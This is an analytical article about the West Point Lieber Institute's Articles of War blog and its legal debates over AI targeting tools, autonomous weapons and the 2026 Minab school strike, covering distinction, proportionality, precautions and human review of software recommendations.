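# Articles of War: the West Point Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog and its arguments about military AI

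## What the blog is, who writes it and the law it discusses

Articles of War is the blog of the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, New York. It covers the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how armies may fight, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. Military lawyers, academics and officials write short legal essays for it on current wars and new weapons. It has published about a hundred posts on artificial intelligence since 2020.

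### Founding and name

The blog opened on 5 August 2020. In the welcome post on Articles of War (2020), the two editors-in-chief promised about one post a week on the balance between "military operational demands and humanitarian concerns". They were almost certainly Shane Reeves, then an Army colonel, and Sean Watts, a law professor. *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Articles of War!*, a post on the older international-law blog Opinio Juris, listed both among seven launch authors, and the other five had signed the remaining opening posts, including Ashley Deeks's on autonomy and military decision-making. Reeves had founded the institute while he headed West Point's law department, according to a speaker's biography at WyTeacherCon, a teachers' conference. The first managing editors were Sasha Radin, who had recently worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Lieutenant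 Colonel Ronald Alcala, who had advised Army commanders on the law of war.

The blog's name refers to the regulations that the Continental Congress adopted for its new army in 1775, which had little to do with limits on fighting. Nearly all 69 articles dealt with discipline and courts-martial, as Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Joshua Berry noted in a launch-day post, *Francis Lieber's Living Legacy* (2020). The editors were also inspired by Francis Lieber, whose work is closer to the blog's subject. Lieber, a Prussian-born veteran of the Napoleonic Wars who taught at Columbia, drafted most of the code of conduct that Abraham Lincoln issued to Union troops in 1863. The Lieber Code regulated combat, captures and confiscations, and later served as a foundation for the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, treaty rules on land warfare that still apply.

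### How it works, and how much it publishes on AI

Articles of War publishes both invited and unsolicited posts. Its *Submissions* page asks for 800 to 2,000 words, and in-house experts, outside specialists or both review the drafts. Ten of the 21 people on its *Editorial Board* page in June 2026 were listed with a military rank. Watts shares the top position with Berry, who is now deputy head of West Point's Department of Law and Philosophy.

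Many posts appear in series, often with an outside partner. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy held the workshop that led to a 2022 series on "responsible AI". NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn hosts the annual CyCon conference, which led to series in 2025 and 2026. Another 2026 series came from a workshop at the National University of Singapore.

Articles of War's *Artificial Intelligence* topic page had 101 posts on 18 November 2026. The page doesn't date the posts, so the yearly figures below are estimates based on their order.

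| Year | Posts on AI (estimate) |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 3 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 20 |
| 2025 | 21 |
| 2026, to 18 November | 36 |

The total is a little rough, because the page includes a poem that ChatGPT wrote about US policy on the International Criminal Court and omits at least two posts from the blog's 2026 series on autonomous weapons. Still, the blog's coverage of AI has clearly grown. In 2026 it published on AI nearly as often as it had once planned to publish on all subjects combined.

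Events and partnerships explain most of the clusters. Seven of the ten posts from 2022 belong to the Geneva series. Many of the 2024 posts were about Gaza, where journalists had reported that Israel was using AI to suggest targets, and five came from a symposium on that war. Much of the 2026 surge came from the autonomous-weapons series, which began in March and ran to at least ten posts. The surge coincided with the last months of work by the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum in Geneva where states have discussed such weapons since 2017.

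### Whose perspective it carries

"US military legal perspective" fairly describes the institution. The Army's academy hosts the blog, and serving officers help to run it. When Major Evin Stovall left the board in June 2026, Berry, Adamson and Watts (2026) thanked him in *Farewell to MAJ Evin Stovall* for handling contracts, "policy compliance" and internal reporting. The institute also hosts a project for a manual on the international law of AI in warfare. According to the blog's guidelines, its articles generally "emphasize military operational perspectives on the law of war".

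The editors nonetheless disclaim any official role. Each post carries a notice that the views are the author's and that the blog does not screen articles "to fit a particular editorial agenda". The same notice appears on the submissions page, a few paragraphs after the editors reserve the right to reject anything outside their "editorial line". The two statements are compatible if "line" means subject matter and quality, but outsiders can't check this because they never see the rejected drafts.

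In April 2026, the *Authors* page of Articles of War listed 486 names between A and W, and about 123 of them, roughly a quarter, carried a military rank. That figure covers writers on every subject, not only AI, and rank is a crude measure of outlook or nationality. Some of the officers are wing commanders or squadron leaders, ranks that US forces do not use. Dan Stigall is listed as a lieutenant colonel on the board's page but has no rank on the *Authors* page. Megan Ezekannagha, who wrote a two-part post in 2026 on AI and artillery, is listed on the blog as an Army captain and at the Strauss Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Texas, as a national security law fellow.

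On AI, eight of the 36 posts from 2026 came through the Singapore workshop or the NATO centre's conference. Not all the writers defend military practice. One post from 2025 concerns "the erosion of civilian protection in Gaza", and a 2026 post on AI targeting has "the illusion of precision" in its title. The label therefore suits the host and the questions better than the answers. A typical post starts from a problem facing a commander or a commander's lawyer, but the writers disagree about the solution.

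### Changes since 2025

The more serious doubt about independence concerns West Point's own faculty. On 13 February 2025 the academy began requiring them to get their department heads' approval before speaking or publishing in their field under the academy's name. The memorandum setting out the rule listed "blog posts" among its examples, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. It followed an executive order in which President Trump barred military academies from promoting "un-American" and "divisive" theories.

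Tim Bakken, a civilian law professor at West Point, sued in September 2025. The docket accompanying *Bakken v. United States Military Academy* (Moore, 2025), a summary of the case, names both Berry and Reeves among the defendants, in their official capacities. Bakken says that Reeves, by then a brigadier general and the academy's dean, had also told teachers it was wrong to share personal opinions in class. Higher Ed Dive reports that West Point did not refute this account. The academy's vice dean for operations defended the approval policy as a duty to tell leaders about forthcoming publications. Judge Cathy Seibel was not persuaded and temporarily blocked both restrictions in May 2026.

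By early September she had made the order permanent. Law & Crime's *Judge decrees West Point censored law prof after Trump executive order* reports that she held the challenged policies violated the First Amendment. She barred the academy from enforcing the approval rule against civilian faculty and from preventing Bakken from sharing his views in class. The judgment does not cover uniformed faculty, and the government admitted no liability and kept its right to appeal. None of these reports describes a post on Articles of War that the policy stopped or altered. The policy never applied to guest authors from elsewhere, but the academy's own professors, including several of the blog's editors, worked under it for some 15 months.

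Pressure is also growing on civilian professors at the service academies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, was pushing to cut their number sharply. A draft Pentagon memo blamed "civilian academic norms" for diluting the academies' "focus on lethality". Four of the blog's editors, including Watts, are West Point law professors listed without a military rank on the board's page. No cuts at the institute are known.

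Other changes look routine. In December 2025 the managing editor, Jennifer Maddocks, left West Point for the University of Reading but stayed on the board, and Liisi Adamson, an editor for four years, succeeded her (Articles of War, 2025). The institute, which was called the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare when the blog launched, has also dropped "Land" from its name.

### Two cultures of military law

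*Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013), by the philosopher and lawyer David Luban, is the best-known account of the military perspective on this law. It describes two communities of lawyers who read the same rules differently. Military lawyers start from military necessity, the force an army needs to win, and assume that legal limits must leave room for it. Humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. Military lawyers also tend to call the field the "law of armed conflict", while humanitarian lawyers tend to call it "international humanitarian law".

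Luban argues that the two groups of lawyers disagree about where to find the law as well as about particular rules, so they can't simply look up the answer. Much of this law is custom, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law obliges them. When the ICRC published a large study of customary rules in 2005, US government lawyers replied that one of its proposed rules was "overbroad" and that states were unlikely to accept it. Luban also recounts a British lawyer's story that London finally issued its own military manual because the study was coming and "we needed to get in our retaliation in advance". The US lawyers read gaps in treaties as deliberate choices by governments, while humanitarian lawyers give more weight to international tribunals and to restatements like the ICRC's.

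Pede and Berry's launch-day post belongs to the military culture. They warned that the volume of commentary could lead readers to mistake some writers' hopes for existing law, and they stressed the role of state practice, which the advice of military lawyers helps to shape. But they called outside perspectives essential, because scholars and campaigning groups make the Army examine itself. Luban goes further, arguing that civilian interests belong in any judgment of military necessity, so even a lawyer who starts from necessity has to take the humanitarian reading seriously. Calling an attack necessary implies that the alternatives are worse, and it's hard to say how much worse without counting the harm each would do to people living nearby.

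### The rules of targeting

Three rules come up in almost every post on AI and targeting. Suppose fighters use the top floor of an apartment block as a command post, six families live on the floors below, and an air force commander wants to bomb it.

Distinction is the rule that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at military objectives, fighters, and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. An apartment block is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if the fighters' use of it contributes effectively to their military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The families remain civilians, and nobody may aim at them.

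Proportionality then forbids the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to estimate how many residents the bomb would kill or injure and what it would destroy, and weigh that against the value of disabling this command post, not of winning the war. A post directing an assault counts for more than one where two men staff a radio. The law has no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The strike is judged by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, not by how many people died.

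Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. The commander's staff might watch the block for a day to confirm that the fighters are still there, pick a smaller bomb, warn the families, or wait until they have gone out. If the fighters leave before the aircraft arrives, the commander must call off the attack. These duties apply even when the expected harm is proportionate, so a strike that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful if nobody verified the target.

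A real case shows how far lawyers can differ over such a judgment. In 2011 a UN war crimes tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina after his forces shelled towns in 1995, and it found that the shelling of an apartment used by the Serb leader Milan Martić was disproportionate. A group of experts in military law criticised the judgment. One worry in the military culture is that judges will second-guess decisions that belong to a commander. The appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2012 but, as Luban notes, declined to comment on the finding about the apartment. Watts had served on Gotovina's defence team, according to his biography on Articles of War's *Prof Sean Watts* page. He also sits on a committee that reads drafts of the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, so the two cultures do have some contact.

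### Decision support and autonomy

AI can be used in the attack on the apartment block in two ways. One is a decision-support system, software that sorts information or suggests targets to people, who decide whether to attack. It might compare drone video with intercepted calls, mark the block as a likely command post and estimate how many people live there. An officer then accepts or rejects the suggestion, and the commander judges distinction and proportionality for that specific block.

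An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) uses essentially the same definition. The commander might release an armed drone over the district to find and strike command posts by their radio signals, in which case no person chooses this block as a target. The commander still has to respect all three rules, but must do so before launch, for buildings that no one has yet looked at. That means limiting where the drone flies, for how long and what it may hit. If a family moves in after the launch, a person can prevent a strike on the block only if they are still watching and can recall the drone.

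Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in who makes the final decision, not in how advanced the software is. The same image-recognition program is decision support when it marks a building on an analyst's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon when it guides a drone into its top floor without anyone approving the strike.

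## The argument that AI targeting tools help armies obey the law

In one common kind of mistaken strike, a commander approves an attack without seeing a report that someone in a busy headquarters overlooked or sent to the wrong desk. The case for decision-support systems is that they should make such mistakes rarer by pulling together everything an army knows about a building or a person. Michael Schmitt, a distinguished scholar at West Point and emeritus professor at the US Naval War College, applied this argument to two Israeli systems in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

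He was responding to +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. In November 2023 they reported that a system called Gospel was recommending the homes of suspected militants for attack, and called Israel's targeting operation a "mass assassination factory". In April 2024 +972 reported that officers treated the output of another system, Lavender, almost as if it were a human decision. The Israeli military replied that some of the claims were "baseless in fact" and that others were based on a misreading of its directives and the law.

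Before describing the systems, Schmitt warned readers that he had no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces were using them. He worked from media reports, the military's explanations, his own experience of targeting and long discussions with specialists. He therefore explained how an army could use such tools lawfully, but he could not show that Israel did and didn't claim to.

### From a suggestion to a strike

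Gospel points to objects, such as buildings, that might be military objectives. It does this by cross-referencing information that analysts have already entered, presumably including satellite images, drone footage and phone intercepts. If it points to the apartment block with the command post, then according to Schmitt an intelligence analyst checks the block against a written procedure based on the treaty definition of a military objective. The analyst may reject the suggestion, and can apparently open the raw intelligence behind it.

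If the analyst accepts it, at least one more senior intelligence officer evaluates that conclusion. The block then goes to a planning cell of operators, planners, intelligence analysts and lawyers. They, not Gospel, decide whether and how to attack it, choose the weapon, judge proportionality and consider precautions.

Lavender deals with people, and Schmitt calls it a "smart database". An analyst who has intercepted a call about a coming rocket attack can search it for everything on file about the phone's owner. The same later stages apparently follow. By Schmitt's account, Lavender does not classify people as fighters, produce a kill list or predict who will join an armed group.

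That description conflicts with +972's. The magazine reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. A database that only returns stored records can contain mistakes, but only a system that sorts people into fighters and others can have a rate of misidentified fighters. If the 10 percent figure is accurate, Lavender did more than Schmitt thought.

### The three rules

On distinction, Schmitt claims that a modern army collects more information than its staff can read. He says Gospel and Lavender pick out the relevant items, which gives analysts more time to examine each target. The tools also update information faster than people can, so analysts are less likely to rely on "stale" data. He accepts that the software narrows what an analyst sees, and that the benefit depends on the accuracy of the process behind each result.

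US experience gives some reason to doubt that armies make fewer mistakes when they can see more. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts a strike near Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software found the vehicle, as its designers intended, but the detection did not establish who was inside.

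Shabibi argues more broadly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven wouldn't prove that Maven caused it, because the fighting changed too. But people who say that such tools protect civilians also need evidence, and Schmitt's post offers reasoning instead. Early Pentagon figures, published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the present system.

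Schmitt's boldest claim is that an army with a tool that can find a decisive report in seconds could sometimes breach its duty to take precautions by not using it. He calls this "at least arguable" because the tool makes searching for that report a feasible way to verify a target. The reasoning is sound if the tool is reliable. Buying such a tool also creates a risk for the army, because a commander whose software has given a warning can hardly claim that nobody could have known.

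The claimed benefit for proportionality is indirect. Neither system estimates civilian harm, but planners who know which floor the fighters use can choose a weapon that spares the other floors. This helps only if planners are trying to minimise the harm. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Mako and Al-Thani, 2026), another Articles of War post, repeats reports that Israeli forces allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member, and often struck such men at home. If officers treated 20 deaths as a standing allowance instead of judging each attack separately, better information about the building would have done little to protect the people inside.

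### The 20-second approvals

According to +972's sources, officers sometimes approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds each and were not required to examine the raw intelligence. Some commentators added that officers checked only that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 10,000 names in about 56 hours. With a 10 percent error rate, about 1,000 of those people would be wrongly listed, and checking their sex would not identify the men listed by mistake.

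Schmitt replies that the figure covers only one step of a longer process. To judge it, one would need to know how Lavender produced the result and what happened after the 20 seconds. Some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take little time to verify, while a suspected fighter who isn't fighting at that moment takes far more.

The reply is a fair point about evidence, but it works only if the later steps also check whether the target is a fighter. In Schmitt's description, a senior analyst reviews the first analyst's conclusion, and the planning cell then decides whether and how to attack. The cell's listed concerns include timing, weapons, proportionality and precautions, but don't clearly include rechecking the target's status. The senior analyst may therefore be the only later check on that status, and neither Schmitt nor +972's critics of the system can offer records of that analyst's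 work. Lavender's targets were mostly the difficult kind, suspects identified through a database rather than objects such as rocket launchers.

Mako and Al-Thani take the same reports to show human review becoming nominal. Their post is about the US position in the Group of Governmental Experts, which favours "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a fixed standard. They think this can work in short, narrow engagements where operators stay focused. In a long war, when a system generates tens of thousands of potential targets, they expect people to become a "rubber stamp". They acknowledge that Israeli systems and rules differ from American ones, but they present the 20-second figure and the error rate largely as fact, with no new evidence for either. They explain how review could fail but still rely on +972's sources for evidence that it did.

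Schmitt calls reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems generate "especially troubling" and lists laziness, incompetence and bias towards machines among the possible causes. But he also thinks that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine's output, and that commanders are particularly unlikely to surrender a decision. Both tendencies are plausible, and which one prevails probably depends on how many suggestions arrive and how hard it is to reject them.

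### Faster artillery, the same rules

Counterfire, the practice of finding and striking enemy artillery, is an easier case for the defenders of AI. A howitzer is a military objective wherever it stands, so nobody has to work out whether the target is civilian. *Fighting at Machine Speed* (Ezekannagha, 2026) examines how the US Army could use AI for counterfire. Ezekannagha is an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard and a law student.

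The process begins when a radar tracks an incoming round and calculates where it came from. A fires cell, the staff who coordinate artillery, validates the target and makes sure no friendly aircraft are in the way. A fire direction centre refines the calculations, and the guns or rocket launchers fire. A rocket takes roughly a minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away, and the staff work takes another one to two minutes at best. By then, the enemy crew may have driven off. Since the Army can't shorten the flight or slow the enemy down, it tries to save time on the staff work.

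Three systems are meant to help:

| System | What it speeds up |
|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combining sensor data, ranking targets and preparing target files, mostly for planned strikes |
| TITAN, an intelligence ground station | Adding other intelligence to the radar's location and sending a recommendation to artillery units |
| ASTARTE | Tracking and predicting who is using the airspace |

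TITAN's contribution matters for civilians as well as for speed, because the radar shows only where a gun was at one moment, not whether it is still there or what stands beside it.

In the second part, Ezekannagha argues that none of this changes what the law requires. The three targeting rules still apply, and commanders must assess the available information in good faith, though AI changes how much they have. She says the law doesn't require an army to adopt any particular technology, which is more cautious than Schmitt's suggestion. But once the Army has fielded a system, she thinks good faith requires commanders to learn how it works and build it into their procedures.

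How much care is feasible depends on the time available. A battery answering incoming fire may have to act on incomplete information, and the law allows that. Commanders planning a strike in advance have more time and must take more care. In either case, they can't treat the software's recommendation as settling proportionality. Ezekannagha wants units to check the systems' data on a schedule, name the people responsible for updates and control who can change no-strike lists or estimates of civilian harm. Operators must also be able to edit a fire command, because otherwise the system is effectively making the legal judgment, even though a person authorises the shot. She assumes that the systems have already passed their legal reviews.

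Her safeguards are sensible, but they take people and time, which the Army is using AI to save. She cites an exercise in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the efficiency of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The saving is impressive, but it leaves about one person for every hundred who might once have noticed a mistake. Better software may make up for some of that loss, but the exercise measured efficiency, not how many errors the smaller team would catch.

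### The strike on the Minab school

A US strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, tested these arguments on a fixed site. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was not a lawful target, but it shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security, a US law and policy site, describes as lawful targets.

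Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites the local prosecutor's count of 156. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, gives at least 175. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Iranian state media reported 168 dead in all, but according to CNN, they reported 168 children and 14 adults dead.

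The target data were years out of date. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, shows that workers had added separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In March the New York Times reported that a military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said that relying on old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

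Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), describes general warnings in the military's databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely outdated. His sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts to re-verify were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

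In September the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the naval compound. The mission did not mean that US commanders knew they were bombing a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its finding that they acted with "recklessness" and that failing to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its report isn't legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

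By Ezekannagha's reasoning, this strike called for more care than counterfire does, because the building had stood there for years and the attackers could prepare before the war began. The US military's own law-of-war manual, which she quotes, lists reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals among the possible precautions. Schmitt's hope that software would reduce reliance on stale data is harder to support here, because even fast software can update a target file only if someone has entered newer information or connected it to a source that has it. Still, the platform's warnings were correct, and a defender of these tools can reasonably say that the people who ignored the warnings failed and that more automation might have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's summary of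 Los Angeles Times reporting.

### What part AI played

US officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets during the wider campaign, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepts, identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated attack plans.

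Its role in this strike is less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people were at fault. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* drew a similar conclusion from New York Times reporting that indicated the attack did not necessarily involve the parts of Maven powered by Anthropic's Claude model.

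Bloomberg later reported a larger role for the software. In October, its sources in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission it linked to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays these findings and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

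The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left an old label in a database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved the strike. People could have made mistakes at both ends while the software made the original error look more trustworthy. But Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has published no findings that would confirm it.

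Articles of War appears to have published no post on the strike, and the legal debate took place largely on other sites. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) published *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* on Opinio Juris, where Dorsey is managing editor. They begin with Minab and the Pentagon's failure to issue an official statement four and a half months later. As the title indicates, they see AI-enabled targeting as a strain on the structure of the law. This criticism is broader than blaming a defective database, and pointing to the officer who approved the strike doesn't answer it, because human approval protects civilians only if the officer has the time and information to refuse. Schmitt could accept that point, but he would presumably reply that a badly run targeting process is unlawful with or without AI, and that the remedy is to run it properly.

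The Völkerrechtsblog post proposes a narrower answer, that an army's duty to verify targets includes verifying that any AI system it relies on for targeting is accurate and reliable. This fits well with Schmitt's condition that the tools work, but it would require the army to demonstrate that they do.

### How much checking people do

The two sides disagree more about how armies will use the time that targeting software saves than about the rules. Schmitt expects analysts to spend more time on each target, while his critics expect commanders to go through more targets. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, yet CNN reported that commanders still skipped re-verification to save time. In that campaign, at least, the time saved did not go into the longer review of each target that Schmitt hoped for.

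Ordinary computer logs could provide much of the evidence, including how long an analyst kept each suggestion open, whether the analyst looked at the raw intelligence, and who dismissed a warning. Records of the senior review would show how often the second officer disagreed with the first. A low rejection rate could mean either good suggestions or careless approval. To tell the two apart, an independent team would have to re-examine a random sample of approved targets and count the mistakes reviewers had let through.

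Assessments after a strike would help too. For Minab, the military finished the first two stages of its standard assessment within a week. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, according to Cohen. A US official told him that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it. That inquiry reached Central Command in April, and Cohen's sources say that only a handful of officers may see the details. Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections, and the inquiry is not known to have been released since. Israel has never published the procedure its analysts are supposed to follow.

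## The argument that compliance must be built in before a system is used

An officer checking a target at short notice has to rely on the software and data already in place. Some writers on Articles of War therefore want lawyers involved while engineers are still building the system. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued for this on the blog's first day in *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020).

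### Writing a legal test into software

Deeks's example concerns detention. In a war between states, an army may intern civilians only if they pose an imperative threat to security. She imagines a tool that predicts how dangerous each internee is, and divides the work into three phases.

Lawyers and officials first identify the relevant law, in this case Articles 42 and 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and the facts that matter most under it. These facts might include a person's hostile acts, age, past detentions, tribal ties and contacts with armed groups. Data scientists then work with lawyers and operators to code the facts into an algorithm and train it on past cases. They might set the algorithm to show only predictions with a high confidence score. Once the tool is in use, a military lawyer interprets its prediction, decides whether the person meets the legal test and advises the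 commander.

Some of the technical choices in the second phase are also legal decisions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 internees are dangerous and the tool classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It will flag 45 dangerous people and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the people it flags pose no threat. A stricter threshold would spare some of the harmless people but miss more of the dangerous ones. If no lawyer decides how to trade off these errors, a programmer will. The training data are also a problem, because they record whom earlier commanders chose to hold, and a detainee can't show that he would have done no harm if released.

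Deeks expected this kind of work to move legal decisions from the field to Washington. Commanders and their lawyers usually decide in the field which facts matter about a particular detainee or target, but people building an algorithm have to settle much of that in advance and for every case. That would give the State and Justice Departments, which also interpret the law of armed conflict, time to get involved. She points to two precedents. The Obama administration required agencies to get approval from many officials before cyber operations, and after the Supreme Court let Guantánamo detainees challenge their detention, lawyers from several departments helped decide which of them to keep holding.

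She thought the military might resist sharing its authority, the departments might not agree on which facts to include, and commanders might not want to replace a flexible verbal standard with numbers. But this approach could also let the military use the tool with more confidence and diplomats discuss it more fully with allies. Even if the Pentagon kept other departments out, she thought more of its own offices might take part.

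In a later post, *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), Deeks lists other predictions that armies may want, including whether an attack would be proportionate. It is hard to see which past cases could train an algorithm to predict this, because judges and military lawyers disagreed about the shelling of even a single apartment in the Gotovina case.

### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The blog's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) examined how such principles relate to binding law.

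Principles for responsible military AI are policy rather than law, as Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy explains in *The Nexus between Responsible Military AI and International Law* (2022). They can still support the law by guiding armies on how to apply general rules to AI, or by requiring reliability, because an unreliable system is likely to break those rules. They can also demand more than the law does. The principles could eventually become customary law if states followed them out of a sense of legal obligation. Until then, a government can change its own principles unilaterally.

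Merel Ekelhof, then a foreign exchange officer in the Pentagon's AI office, stresses in *Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice* that the American principles add to the law of war, the Constitution and federal statute rather than replace them. She also argues that a single review before a system is used cannot guarantee that the principles are followed, because engineers, buyers, testers and commanders all affect the result.

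Michael Meier, then the senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the Army's top lawyer, argues for a similar view in *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*. Army lawyers generally review a weapon only twice, early in development and before the first production contract, and many decisions come between those reviews. Lawyers are also not ethicists, so he suggests a team that includes ethicists, technologists and senior policy officials.

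His most important reason is that many military AI systems are not weapons, so US policy does not require a legal review of them. In a 2020 exercise the Army linked three such systems. TITAN, the ground station now meant to help with counterfire, produced targeting data; Prometheus identified targets; and FIRESTORM matched them with available weapons. Together they cut the process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Because a commander still chose the target, none of the three needed a weapons review. By that reasoning, much of the decision-support software discussed above would not need review either. Meier considers extending reviews to such systems but thinks it might be too burdensome.

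Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, questions the principle that people must remain responsible for what AI systems do. In *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, he imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one each striking a school after mistaking it for a command post. The law sometimes holds nobody criminally liable for a reasonable human mistake, and he asks why someone must always be liable for the same mistake when AI is involved. He discusses, as one option, prosecuting the system's testers if they should have foreseen the error and failed to guard against it. That would give developers and testers a strong reason to take the law seriously before anyone uses the system.

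Vestner's warning about unilateral change soon became relevant. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking about responsible AI as idealism and told the Pentagon to use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. Because the 2020 principles were only policy, he could change direction without asking Congress or any ally.

### What a commander needs to understand

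Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that armies can't apply the targeting rules properly with software they don't understand. A neural network calculates its output using millions or billions of parameters, and even its designers often can't trace a recommendation back to reasons a person would recognise.

Sullivan argues that distinction requires a commander to judge honestly, from the available facts, whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, which is difficult if the software hides the facts behind its recommendation. Proportionality depends on the value of a target, which changes as the war develops, so a commander who can't see how the software weighed that value may lose control of the assessment. Precautions require verification, which is hard when nobody knows what information pointed to the target.

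Sullivan also thinks governments have lost interest in the problem. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability a core principle, but its revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. The US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for transparent data sources and design procedures but doesn't mention explainability. He predicts that the rush to adopt systems nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe". That claim is much stronger than his argument supports, because an opaque system could still make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

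Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the best objection. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help engineers, while soldiers need to predict when a system will fail. He compares these soldiers to the handler of a combat dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood describes an image classifier that highlighted almost the same parts of a photograph as evidence for both a Siberian husky and a transverse flute. A soldier with seconds to decide might mistake such highlighting for a justification. Commanders might conclude that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, and cut the operator training that makes its behaviour predictable.

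Wood's argument works best for weapons with a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles. But knowing that software is usually right does not verify a particular target, so an analyst looking at the apartment block needs to see the intercepted call and when it was made. Software can show its sources without explaining its internal calculations. Sullivan's argument about precautions mostly requires this more limited transparency, which is also easier to build.

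Some evidence comes from an experiment in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to decide on strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They concluded that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

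These results should make critics more careful about assuming that soldiers defer to machines. They don't show that explanations protect civilians, because greater trust in a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is right. An experiment also can't easily reproduce months of war in which officers have to review thousands of names. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

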